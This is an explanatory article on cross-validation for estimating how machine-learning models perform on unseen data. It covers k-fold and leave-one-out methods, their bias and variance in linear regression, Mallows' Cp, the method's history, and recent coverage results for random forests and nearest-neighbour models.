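# Cross-validation as a way to estimate how machine-learning models perform on unseen data

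## Training error, test error and k-fold splitting

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on unseen data, using only the data already available. The analyst divides a dataset into parts, fits the model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The average of these scores is the estimate. The idea dates from the 1930s, and it works with nearly any kind of model because it needs only a fitting routine and a way to score predictions.

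*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) distinguishes two uses of k-fold cross-validation: estimating the error of a single model fixed in advance, and picking the best of several candidates. The data is usually split into five or ten parts, though the same paper notes that there is still no principled method for choosing the number. Cross-validation is widely used in empirical science, but its theoretical properties remain poorly understood, according to *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025).

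### Models, losses and errors

A model is a function that takes the known features of a case and predicts something unknown about it. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses "model" only for this finished function and calls the algorithm that finds it the learner. Its running example is a dataset of 270 patients with 13 features each, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test. The learner uses these records to produce a model that predicts whether a patient has heart disease. The same learner will produce a somewhat different model from the records of 270 other patients.

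A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is. For quantities, the common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and true values. Its average over many cases is the mean squared error. For categories, the simplest choice is a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average is then the share of cases the model gets wrong, or one minus its accuracy.

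Training error is a model's average loss on the very data that went into fitting it. Anyone can compute it. Generalisation error is the expected loss on new cases from the same population, and outside a simulation nobody can compute it, because it is an average over an endless supply of cases that nobody has. It also comes in two versions, which are easy to run together. In the notation of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, with (X, Y) for the training data, f for the model fitted to them and L for the loss, they are:

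Err_XY = E[ L( f(x_new), y_new ) | X, Y ]

Err = E[ Err_XY ]

Err_XY is the fitted model's average error on new cases, with the training data held fixed. Err is the average of Err_XY over all training sets of the same size that could be drawn, with a new model fitted to each. A hospital about to use a particular rule needs to know Err_XY, whereas a researcher comparing two learners for datasets of 270 patients needs to know Err. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues proved that cross-validation comes closer to estimating Err than Err_XY, even though it uses only the data at hand.

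### Overfitting

Training error is easy to compute, but it can be far lower than the error on new data. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, starts with an extreme example, a model that stores every training case with its label and repeats the label when it sees that case again. Its training error is zero, but it has no basis for predicting the label of any other case. If the labels were coin flips, the model would still score 100% on its training data but would be right only half the time on new data.

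A decision tree can sort patients by yes-or-no questions about their features, and in principle the questions can continue until each leaf of the tree holds a single patient. Wright and colleagues point out that such a tree predicts its training data perfectly but may well fail on a new patient. This is called overfitting. The model has fitted chance details of its training cases along with any pattern they share with the population.

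Even a sensible model overfits to some degree, because the noise in the training data affects both the fitted model and its training error. The amount by which training error falls below generalisation error is called optimism, a term that Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces to the statistician Bradley Efron.

### A single split

The obvious remedy is to keep some data out of training. The analyst shuffles the cases, fits the model on one portion (the training set) and scores it once on the rest (the test set, or hold-out set). *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as the typical split, with 90/10 as an option for large datasets.

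This works for one model with fixed settings. Most learners, however, come with hyperparameters, settings that the analyst must choose before fitting, such as the greatest depth a tree may reach. Suppose the analyst tries twenty depths and keeps the one that does best on the test set. The test set has now taken part in building the model, and the winning score is partly luck. That is a form of leakage, the general term for any route by which information from the test data reaches the fitting. The standard answer is a three-way split. Candidate models train on the training set and compete on a validation set, and only the winner meets the test set. (Usage is loose, and some writers swap the words "validation" and "test".)

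Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training. If an analyst divides the 270 heart patients 60/20/20, 162 are used for training, 54 for choosing a model and 54 for the final score. If the model would have done better with more cases, that score understates how well it would perform if fitted to all 270. The analyst can refit the model to all the data afterwards, and Raschka recommends considering this, but then no untouched data remain to score it on.

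The score is also noisy. The standard deviation of an accuracy estimate is approximately the square root of A(1 − A)/n, where A is the accuracy and n is the number of test cases. With 54 test patients and an accuracy of 85%, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 75% to 95%. Making the interval ten times narrower would require a hundred times as many test patients.

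Even that understates the problem, because it treats the model as fixed. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) splits the variance of a hold-out estimate into two terms. One comes from the choice of test cases and shrinks in proportion to their number. The other comes from the choice of training cases, because a different draw would have produced a different model with a different true error. The size of this second term depends on the learner's stability, meaning how little its output changes when a few training cases change. With a fixed dataset, a larger test set leaves fewer cases for training, so the analyst cannot reduce both terms at once.

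A random split can, by chance, give the training and test sets noticeably different proportions of each class. Raschka shows a random split of the iris dataset, a standard collection of 150 flowers with 50 from each of three species. The 50-flower test set included 12, 22 and 16 of the three species, which left 38, 28 and 34 in the training set.

### The k-fold procedure

Cross-validation keeps the principle of the split and lets every case serve on both sides of it. For k folds and n cases:

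1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into k parts, the folds, of equal or nearly equal size.
2. Set fold 1 aside and fit the model on the other k − 1 folds.
3. Use that model to predict each case in fold 1, and record the losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fold 2 set aside, then fold 3, and so on to fold k, starting the fitting afresh each time.
5. Average all n losses.

As a formula, with f₋ⱼ for the model fitted without fold j:

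CV = (1/n) × Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} L( f₋ⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The outer sum runs over the k folds and the inner sum over the cases in each fold. Each case is a test case exactly once and a training case k − 1 times, and no model predicts a case used to fit it. With ten folds, the heart data yield ten models, each fitted to 243 patients and tested on the other 27, and the average covers all 270 patients.

After cross-validation, the analyst normally discards the k models and fits a final one to the whole dataset. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same approach when cross-validation is used to choose a setting, which is to take the setting with the lowest average error and then train with it on all the data. Cross-validation therefore never scores the final model. The error reported for it is the average for the k discarded models, each trained on slightly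 less data. If the analyst also used that average to choose among candidates, the chosen candidate's figure has the same defect as one from a reused test set. For that reason, the scikit-learn documentation advises keeping a separate test set for the final evaluation even when cross-validation replaces the validation set.

K-fold cross-validation trains each model on only part of the data, 80% with five folds and 90% with ten. Lei shows that it gives an unbiased estimate of the training procedure's average error at that reduced size. Most learners improve with more data, so the estimate tends to be slightly higher than the error of a model trained on all the data. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training case, is a known exception, because its error does not always fall as the training set grows.

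The effect of training on fewer cases is often small compared with the noise in the cross-validation estimate. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) simulates this using datasets of 90 cases and ten features, four of which matter, with a linear regression scored by its mean absolute error. Models fitted to all 90 cases had an average true error of 0.851, while cross-validation with training sets of 80 gave an average estimate of 0.859. The difference of 0.008 was negligible compared with how much the cross-validation estimates varied from one dataset to another.

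### Variants

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k to its maximum value, n, the number of cases. Each fold contains one case, each model trains on all the others, and the learner has to run n times.

Stratified cross-validation assigns cases to folds so that each fold has about the same mix of categories as the whole dataset. The scikit-learn guide gives an example with 50 cases, five of which belong to a rare class. If the cases are split into three folds in the order they are stored, all five rare cases fall in the last fold, and the model tested on that fold has trained on none of them. Stratified folds contain two, two and one. The guide also warns that stratifying makes the folds more alike, so the spread of scores between folds understates the uncertainty.

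Repeated cross-validation runs the whole k-fold procedure several times with new shuffles and averages the results, so the estimate depends less on any one division into folds. Repeating leave-one-out is pointless because there is only one way to divide the data.

Random-split cross-validation, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation or repeated hold-out, draws a new random training and test set each round and averages the results. The analyst can choose the number of rounds and the size of the test set separately, but some cases may land in several test sets and others in none.

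An analyst can keep related observations on the same side of the split. Group-wise cross-validation does this with whole groups, such as all the samples from one patient, and blocked cross-validation does it with contiguous blocks of space or time.

*Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) used stratified ten-fold cross-validation because its dataset was small, and a single hold-out test set might have contained no examples of some rare types of information. It used ten folds in line with the common view that ten is a good compromise, a view strongly influenced by experiments Ron Kohavi published in 1995.

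The extra fitting can make performance estimates more accurate on small datasets. Raschka reports direct evidence from a 2003 comparison by Hawkins and co-workers, who used a dataset of 469 chemical compounds. They fitted ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, to training sets of 100 compounds and estimated R², the share of variation that the model explains. Over 75 repetitions, the gap between the true R² and the leave-one-out estimate, which used only the 100 training compounds, had a standard deviation of 0.149. With separate test sets of 50, 20 and 10 compounds, the standard deviations were 0.184, 0.305 and 0.504.

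### Five numbers by hand

A simple example is a model with no features that always predicts the mean of its training data. Fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it predicts 4. Its absolute errors are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 6, and their squares add up to 50, so the training mean squared error is 50/5 = 10.

Now leave each number out in turn and predict it from the mean of the other four:

| Left out | Mean of the other four | Error | Squared error |
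|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 14.0625 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |

The squared errors add up to 78.125, so their mean, the leave-one-out estimate, is 15.625. This is more than 50% higher than the training error for the same learner on the same five numbers.

The last row shows why the two figures differ. When 10 is in the training data, it pulls the mean up to 4, and the error on it is 6. When it is left out, the mean is 2.5 and the error is 7.5. The other numbers also pull the mean towards themselves, but less. Leaving a number out multiplies its error by 5/4 here (n/(n − 1) in general), so its squared error grows by a factor of 25/16. With 100 numbers, that factor would be about 1.02, and the choice between the two figures would hardly matter.

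The table also lists the possible hold-out results. An analyst who had set aside one number at random as a test set would have reported a squared error between 0 and 56.25, depending on which number was drawn. The model to keep is the one fitted to all five numbers, which predicts 4, and the five means in the table are no longer needed.

### Bias, variance and coverage

The 15.625 is an estimate, and it can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each on a fresh dataset, minus the true value. Training error has an optimistic bias, so it makes the model look better than it is. A hold-out or cross-validated error usually has a mild pessimistic bias. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. An unbiased estimate can still be useless if its variance is so high that any single run may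 land far from the true value.

How much bias matters depends on what the estimate is for. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. An evaluation that underestimates each by 10 percentage points still ranks them correctly, so it can be used to choose the best model but not to tell a customer how accurate that model is.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, with a stated level such as 90%, that is meant to express this uncertainty. The usual way to compute a 90% interval is to divide the standard deviation of the n losses by √n, which gives the standard error, and then go 1.645 standard errors to either side of the average. For the five numbers, the standard error is about 10.4 and the interval runs from −1.6 to 32.8. A squared error cannot be negative, so the method has clearly failed here, which is unsurprising with five observations,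 one of them far from the rest.

Coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, is a better check than looking for absurd endpoints. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. If it has 70%, it is too narrow or in the wrong place. Measuring coverage requires choosing Err or Err_XY as the true value and knowing what it is, which in practice takes a simulation or a very large reserve of data. Coverage needs checking for cross-validation because the recipe wrongly treats the n losses as independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training folds.

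### Independent observations from the right population

Cross-validation assumes that the observations are independent of one another and come from the population in which the model will be used. A left-out case can stand in for a new one only if both conditions hold, and the procedure itself cannot check them. The usual form of this assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). According to the scikit-learn guide, this rarely holds in practice.

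Samples are not independent when, for instance, a medical dataset has several from each patient. A random split puts some of a patient's samples in the training folds and others in the test fold, so a flexible model can score well by using patterns specific to those patients, which don't help it predict for new ones. Keeping each patient's samples in one fold removes the problem, provided the analyst knows the samples are grouped.

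Data from the wrong population is a harder problem. If all the patients in a dataset attended one hospital, the cross-validated error estimates how the model would do on more patients from that hospital. Changing the folds or adding repetitions will not make it an estimate for another hospital, because the dataset contains nobody from there.

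## Linear regression, where every error can be calculated

In least-squares regression, if the observations are independent, the linear model is correct and the features follow a normal distribution, we can use algebra to calculate the expected training error, the expected error on new data and the expected cross-validation estimate. This doesn't require simulation or a large held-out dataset.

In this setting each outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus noise:

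y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The noise ε has mean zero and variance s² and does not depend on the features. The features also have mean zero, and there is no intercept. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on the n training observations. Because the noise is unpredictable, even a model with the true weights has an expected squared error of s² on new data. In units of s², the lowest expected error any model can have on new data is therefore 1. The example below uses 100 observations and 20 features, as does one of the simulations by Bates and colleagues.

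### Training error and the true error

A least-squares prediction for a training case is a weighted sum of all n training outcomes. The weight on the case's own outcome is the case's leverage, hᵢ. Leverage depends only on the features, lies between 0 and 1, and is high for cases with unusual feature values. The n leverages add up to p, so here they average 0.2.

The residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. In matrix form, with H for the matrix of weights, the residuals are (I − H)ε. Applying I − H twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the residual of case i has variance (1 − hᵢ)s². Summing over all n cases gives s²(n − p), and dividing by n gives the expected training error:

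E[training error] = s²(n − p)/n

In the example, this is 80/100 = 0.80, which is below 1, so the fitted model has a lower error on its training data than the true weights do.

On a new case the model makes two errors. One is the new noise, with variance s². The other comes from the fitted weights, which miss the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where X is the table of training features. For a new case with features x₀, the expected squared error is therefore

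s² + s² E[x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀]

If the features have covariance matrix Σ, then x₀x₀ᵀ averages Σ. For normal features, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), a standard property of the inverse Wishart distribution. The two matrices cancel, leaving p/(n − p − 1), so correlations among the features make no difference. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give this derivation, which needs p to be smaller than n − 1. The result is

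E[error on new data] = s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = s²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

With 100 observations and 20 features, the error on new cases is 99/79 = 1.253, and the training error, 0.80, is 36% lower. Fitting the noise lowers the model's error on the training cases by 0.20 and raises its error on new ones by 0.253. With 1,000 observations and the same 20 features, the training error would be 0.980 and the error on new cases 1.020, so in large samples training error can be close to the error on new cases.

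### Bias and the number of folds

In k-fold cross-validation each model trains on m = n(k − 1)/k observations. A left-out case is a new case to the model that predicts it, so its expected loss is the generalisation error with m in place of n:

E[cross-validation] = s²(m − 1)/(m − p − 1)

The losses are correlated with one another, but that affects only the variance of their average, not its expected value.

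| Estimate | Cases in each training set | Expected value | Difference from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 100 | 0.800 | −36% |
| 2-fold | 50 | 1.690 | +35% |
| 5-fold | 80 | 1.339 | +7% |
| 10-fold | 90 | 1.290 | +3% |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 1.256 | +0.3% |
| True error | 100 | 1.253 | |

All the cross-validated figures are too high because of the smaller training sets. Subtracting the true error from the expected estimate gives the bias:

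bias = s² × p × (n/k) / [(m − p − 1)(n − p − 1)]

With plenty of data, this is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling the number of folds about halves it. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) derives the same dependence on k for learners that improve more slowly than least squares as data is added.

Averaging over folds lowers the variance of the estimate, as *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) points out, but it does not reduce this bias. A single hold-out test of a model trained on 90 cases has the same expected value, 1.290.

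Two-fold cross-validation overestimates the error here by nearly as much as training error underestimates it, and it can be much worse. With 40 features instead of 20, the true error is 1.678. Training error averages 0.600, while cross-validation gives 1.816 with ten folds, 1.690 with leave-one-out and 5.444 with two folds. The two-fold estimate is so high because each model has to estimate 40 weights from 50 cases, and least squares becomes very unstable when the number of features approaches the number of cases. So cross-validation is less biased than training error only if its training sets are large enough for the learner to perform about as well as it does on the full data.

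With 20 features and ten folds, the bias of 0.037 is small compared with how much an error estimate varies from one dataset to the next. Multiplying the training error by 1.566 gives an unbiased estimate here, but if the noise is normal, that estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.198 across datasets, more than five times the bias of ten-fold cross-validation. Bates and colleagues likewise found the bias of cross-validation to be much smaller than its variance at the sample sizes they simulated.

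They warn, however, that the balance changes if the number of features grows along with the data. With one feature for every five observations, ten-fold cross-validation overstates the error by about 0.036 however large the dataset becomes, while the noise in the estimate keeps shrinking. The remedy is to use more folds as n grows. (The number of folds affects the variance too, but these formulas cover only the average.)

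### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out has the smallest bias in the table, and for least squares it can be calculated from a single regression instead of 100 separate ones.

Write ŷᵢ for the ordinary prediction of case i and ỹᵢ for the prediction from the model fitted without it. Now replace the real outcome yᵢ with ỹᵢ and fit the model to all n cases. The weights will be the same as those fitted without case i, because they already minimise the squared errors on the other cases and they predict the replaced outcome perfectly. The new prediction for case i is therefore ỹᵢ. But the prediction is also a weighted sum of outcomes with weight hᵢ on the one that changed, so it must have moved from ŷᵢ to ŷᵢ + hᵢ(ỹᵢ − yᵢ). Both expressions describe the same number:

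ỹᵢ = ŷᵢ + hᵢ(ỹᵢ − yᵢ)

Rearranging gives

yᵢ − ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

The leave-one-out error of a case is its ordinary residual divided by one minus its leverage. A leverage of 0.2 multiplies the residual by 1.25, and a leverage of 0.5 doubles it. In the earlier example with five numbers, each number had a leverage of 1/5 in the mean, which gave the factor of 5/4.

The sum of the squared leave-one-out errors is called PRESS, short for prediction sum of squares:

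PRESS = Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ) ]²

Dividing PRESS by n gives the leave-one-out estimate. An ordinary residual has variance (1 − hᵢ)s², so a leave-one-out error has variance s²/(1 − hᵢ). If every leverage were 0.2, the expected estimate would be 1.25. Real leverages vary around 0.2, and the high ones raise the estimate by more than the low ones reduce it, so the expected estimate is 1.256.

In 1979 Golub, Heath and Wahba studied generalized cross-validation, a version that replaces each case's leverage with the average leverage. For ordinary regression it is the training error divided by (1 − p/n)². They used it to choose how strongly ridge regression should shrink its weights. One advantage was that it needs no estimate of the noise variance.

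The shortcut also helps explain why cross-validation gives so little information about the error of the particular model an analyst has fitted. The leave-one-out estimate depends only on the residuals and the leverages, whereas the fitted model's true error depends on how far its weights are from the true ones. With normal noise and fixed features, the residuals are independent of the fitted weights, so they can't show whether a sample has produced unusually bad weights. Bates and colleagues proved this independence for k-fold cross-validation too, and it underlies their result that cross-validation comes closer to Err than to Err_XY.

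### Mallows' Cp and the same-features question

Another approach keeps the training error and adds a correction for its optimism. Suppose an analyst could observe a second outcome for every training case, with the same feature values but fresh noise. The old and new outcomes have the same mean and variance. They differ only in that the old one helped determine the prediction. Expanding the two squared errors and subtracting gives

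E(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where y′ᵢ is the new outcome. Corrections built on this covariance are known as covariance penalties. In least squares the covariance is hᵢs², and since the leverages add up to p, the average optimism is 2ps²/n. That is 0.40 in the example, which brings the training error of 0.80 up to 1.20.

This is the correction behind Cp, a statistic for comparing regressions that use different subsets of the features. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, defined it on another scale:

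Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

RSS is the sum of squared residuals and σ̂² is an estimate of s². Adding n to Cp and multiplying the result by σ̂²/n gives the training error plus 2pσ̂²/n. If a subset of the predictors leaves out nothing important, its Cp should be close to p.

The corrected figure of 1.20 is still below 1.253 because it answers a different question. Mallows treated the features as "fixed design variables" and not as a random sample from a population. This suits a chemist who sets the temperature and pressure of a reaction and will run it again at the same settings. It doesn't suit a hospital, where the next patient will have a new combination of age and test results. New combinations add further error, because they can fall where the training data pinned the model down less firmly. For normal features the addition is

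(s²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

or 0.053 here, which makes up the difference. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that with least squares the expected error at new feature values is never lower than at the old ones. They also showed that this is not a general law, since it can fail for ridge regression with very heavy shrinkage.

Adding both corrections to the training error gives an unbiased estimate without refitting the model or losing training data, but the corrections rely on more assumptions than cross-validation does. Rosset and Tibshirani tested this with 100 observations and 50 features, and with ten features and a strongly nonlinear relationship. Their corrected formula did very well when the true relationship was linear and very poorly when it wasn't. The extra term for new features was accurate when the features were normally or uniformly distributed but too small when their distributions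 had long tails. Leave-one-out cross-validation didn't require a linear relationship or a known noise variance.

However, one version of the corrected formula did slightly better than leave-one-out cross-validation in essentially all the settings, including the nonlinear ones. This version estimates the unknown noise variance from the residuals, which reduces the formula to the training error times a constant, the same rescaling that gave the factor of 1.566 above. Rosset and Tibshirani found its performance a little surprising because the formula's derivation does not account for a wrong model, but they point out that this version is closely related to generalized cross-validation.

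Mallows advised against simply choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. He calculated that, with uncorrelated features and a large sample, this rule could give up to 65% more squared error than keeping every feature, not counting the noise in the outcomes. The rule does badly when many subsets have nearly the same score, and he thought no selection rule could be reliable with such data.

### From Larson to Geisser

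Cross-validation was first applied in multiple linear regression, according to the review *Cross-Validation Methods* (2000). Psychologists and educational researchers had noticed that a regression's multiple correlation, the correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes, dropped when they tried the same weights on new people. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the use of random splits to S. C. Larson, who in 1931 divided an educational sample at random to measure this drop. Stone considered Larson's conclusions "statistically reckless", but they led R. J. Wherry to work out the adjusted multiple correlation, which corrects the fit by formula, in the same year.

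For decades cross-validation usually meant splitting the data once into two samples. The leave-one-out form came from work on classification in the 1960s, when Peter Lachenbruch developed a suggestion from Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of disputed authorship. Stone credits Mosteller and John Tukey with the first clear general statement of cross-validation, in 1968. Mosteller and Tukey wrote that testing on every case in turn "squeezes the data almost dry", but they worried about the computation. They noted that the effect of dropping a case could sometimes be calculated without a full refit, as with the leverage formula for least squares.

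Stone presented his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. Earlier work had mostly used leave-one-out to assess a finished method, but Stone also used it to choose between methods. In one example, he used the orbits of 27 satellites to estimate the shape of the Earth's gravitational field. Cross-validation selected an eight-term formula with an error score of 1.17. The score rose to 1.63 when he repeated the whole selection with each satellite left out in turn, so that it also accounted for choosing the formula.

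He acknowledged that leave-one-out strictly applies to samples of size n − 1, but thought this "a small price to pay" for a more realistic figure. In the published discussion, A. P. Dawid showed that the estimate is unbiased for that sample size and worked out a correction for a straight line fitted to normal data. With ten points, the correction multiplies the leave-one-out estimate by 0.97. David Hinkley suggested instead comparing results from samples of size n − 2 and n − 1 and extrapolating to n.

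Others in the discussion had larger doubts. Dawid suspected that the estimate might not converge to the right answer as the sample grew. George Barnard thought that the method had "a shaky fundament" and that statisticians should use it only when they had to. R. R. Hocking pointed out that Stone's criterion for choosing regression variables was the same as PRESS, which he credited to a 1971 paper by D. M. Allen. (Later writers usually cite Allen's 1974 paper.) Hocking added that variables chosen this way often predicted poorly on independent data, but he still thought it better to use cross-validation, as a simulation of real validation, than to do without it.

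Seymour Geisser had independently arrived at the same method, which he called predictive sample reuse. His version allowed leaving out several observations at a time, as k-fold cross-validation does. *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (Geisser, 1975) presents it as part of a wider argument that statisticians should spend less effort estimating parameters, which nobody can observe, and more predicting things that people can later check. Geisser thought a single split was wasteful unless the sample was fairly large. He also cautioned that leave-one-out errors depend on one another in a way that errors on a separate validation sample do not.

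## A random forest scored on its own training data

In the least-squares example with 100 cases and 20 features, training error was 36% too low on average and ten-fold cross-validation only 3% too high. But least squares improves quickly with more data, so holding back a tenth of the cases raises its error only slightly. Many flexible learners improve more slowly, and the smaller training sets affect their cross-validation estimates more. In *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-sample Model Performance?* (NeurIPS 2024), Iyengar, Lam and Wang argue that for a wide range of models, k-fold cross-validation estimates the true error no better than training error does. They call training error the "plug-in" estimate. An earlier version, *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, contains the same theorems.

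### The random-forest experiment

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the training cases. Iyengar and colleagues generated regression datasets with ten features and fitted a forest of 50 trees to each. They estimated its mean squared error from the training data and by two-fold, five-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation. Each estimate came with a nominal 90% interval, calculated in the usual way. The target was Err_XY, the error of the fitted forest itself, which they measured on 10,000 new cases. They ran 500 repetitions, with these coverage rates:

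| Cases | Training error | Two-fold | Five-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 77% | 41% | 62% | 69% |
| 2,400 | 77% | 29% | 66% | 72% |
| 4,800 | 86% | 10% | 47% | 85% |

With 9,600 cases, coverage was 85% for training error, 42% for five-fold and 90% for leave-one-out. In a further run of 200 repetitions with 300,000 cases, coverage was 88% for training error and 13% for five-fold. The k-fold intervals covered the truth less often with more data because they narrowed faster than their bias shrank. At 4,800 cases, training error was too low by about 150 on average, while the five-fold estimate was too high by 320 and the two-fold estimate by 1,290. Leave-one-out was within about 30 of the truth on average.

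However, each tree in these forests used unusually few cases, only n^0.4, which is 39 when n is 9,600. Fifty such trees draw at most 1,950 cases, so about 82% of the training cases went unused. With 300,000 cases, that share is about 97%. The training error was therefore mostly an average over unused cases, which makes it close to a hold-out estimate.

In an ordinary forest, each tree trains on n cases drawn with replacement from the n available, so it includes any given case about 63% of the time. If the trees grow until every leaf holds a single case, each tree that includes a case predicts it perfectly. With many trees, the forest's error on a training case is therefore 0.37 times what the other 37% of trees would give alone, and its squared error is about 0.14 times theirs. Since the trees grown without a case give essentially its leave-one-out error, the forest's squared error on its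 training data is about 86% too low, with a thousand training cases or a million.

Bias doesn't fully explain the poor five-fold coverage either. At 4,800 cases the five-fold interval extended about 620 either side of the estimate. If the errors were normal and the interval otherwise accurate, a bias of 320 would reduce coverage only to about 78%, not to the observed 47%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the randomness of the trees. Two forests of 50 small trees can differ noticeably even when fitted to the same data, and cross-validation tests different forests from the one in use, which training error measures directly. The preprint's tables are consistent with this. For forests, the gap between the estimate and the true value varied 1.6 times as much with leave-one-out as with training error. For nearest-neighbour regression, which has no random element, it varied equally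 with both.

### Convergence rates and the two theorems

The theory starts from how quickly a model's predictions settle as the training set size n grows. It assumes that the typical distance between a fitted model's prediction and the prediction it would make with unlimited data shrinks like n^(−γ). The exponent γ, called the convergence rate, is at most 1/2. Linear regression with a fixed number of features reaches 1/2.

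This distance has two parts. The variability part is how much predictions differ from one training set to another, and it shrinks like n^(−γ_v). The systematic part is the gap between the average prediction over training sets and the prediction with unlimited data, and it shrinks like n^(−γ_b). The part that shrinks more slowly sets the overall rate, so γ is the smaller of γ_v and γ_b.

The first theorem of Iyengar and colleagues gives the average bias of each estimate:

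E[training error − true error] = −Θ(n^(−2γ_v))

E[k-fold estimate − true error] = +Θ(n^(−2γ))

E[leave-one-out estimate − true error] = +o(1/n)

Here Θ means "shrinks in proportion to", and o(1/n) means "shrinks faster than 1/n". Because γ is never larger than γ_v, the k-fold bias never shrinks faster than the bias of training error.

Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the q most similar training cases, shows where these terms come from. A training case is its own nearest neighbour, so its outcome makes up 1/q of its own prediction. By the covariance formula used for Mallows' Cp, this makes training error too low by 2s²/q, where s² is the noise variance. Averaging q noisy outcomes also gives the prediction a standard deviation of s/√q. This is why the optimism of training error depends on γ_v alone.

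K-fold cross-validation avoids this problem, but its models train on fewer cases, so the neighbours they use are farther away. With many features, extra data brings the neighbours closer very slowly. In a worst-case example with four features and q growing like n^(2/3), γ_b is 1/12, so the k-fold bias shrinks like n^(−1/6). Halving the bias then takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times as much to halve the width of the interval.

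The second theorem gives the conditions under which the coverage of each interval approaches its nominal level. An interval's width shrinks like n^(−1/2), so a bias of n^(−2γ) becomes negligible only if γ is above 1/4. The same condition applies to γ_v for training error.

| Convergence rate | Training error | k-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_v and γ_b both above 1/4 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
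| γ_v above 1/4, γ_b at or below 1/4 | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| γ_v at or below 1/4 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

Leave-one-out is valid throughout because the theorems assume that removing one case barely changes the model.

Linear regression belongs in the top row. In the experiments, all three intervals for ridge regression had 88% or 89% coverage at 4,800 cases. Nearest neighbours with q growing like n^(2/3) can fall in the middle row, as can the forests with small trees. For a forest whose trees each use n^β cases, γ_v is (1 − β)/2, which is 0.3 in the experiment. The paper allows β up to 2/3, but by its formula γ_v is above 1/4 only if β is below 1/2.

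The nearest-neighbour results are better evidence for the middle row than the forest results, because every training case influences its own prediction. With 9,600 cases and about 900 neighbours, coverage was 88% for training error, 61% for five-fold and 88% for leave-one-out. The preprint also reports a test on a public dataset of a million records, using the records left out of training to measure the true error. With 40,000 training cases, coverage was 90% for training error and 81% for five-fold.

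### Rates and constants

The theorems compare only how fast the biases shrink, and two biases can shrink at the same rate while one stays many times larger than the other.

This happens in least-squares regression. With a fixed number of features p and a large n, the size of the bias is about 2ps²/n for training error and ps²/((k − 1)n) for k-fold cross-validation. Both are proportional to 1/n, so they rank equally under the theorems. But the bias of training error is 2(k − 1) times as large, or 8 times with five folds and 18 times with ten.

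The difference matters unless the dataset is large. With 20 features and normal noise, training error needs about 30,000 cases before its bias falls below a tenth of the half-width of a 90% interval. Ten-fold cross-validation needs about 130. The number of cases needed for training error grows with the square of the number of features, so 40 features would require about 120,000.

The difference is even larger in one of the paper's own experiments, where the task was to divide money among five assets to limit the average loss in the worst fifth of outcomes. The model used about 30 nearest neighbours at the largest sample size. The experiment falls in the bottom row of the table, where training error and k-fold are both invalid in theory and their biases shrink at the same rate. Yet with 9,600 cases, training error was off by 1.11 on average and five-fold cross-validation by only 0.03. The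 training-error interval never contained the true value, while the five-fold interval did 66% of the time and the leave-one-out interval 89%.

### Models outside the theorems

The theorems require a smooth loss, although Iyengar and colleagues extend the results to some losses with corners, such as absolute error. The theorems do not cover the 0-or-1 loss used for classification accuracy, because it jumps between its two values. The number of folds must also stay fixed as the data grows. Letting it grow too would reduce the k-fold bias, but Iyengar and colleagues leave that to future work.

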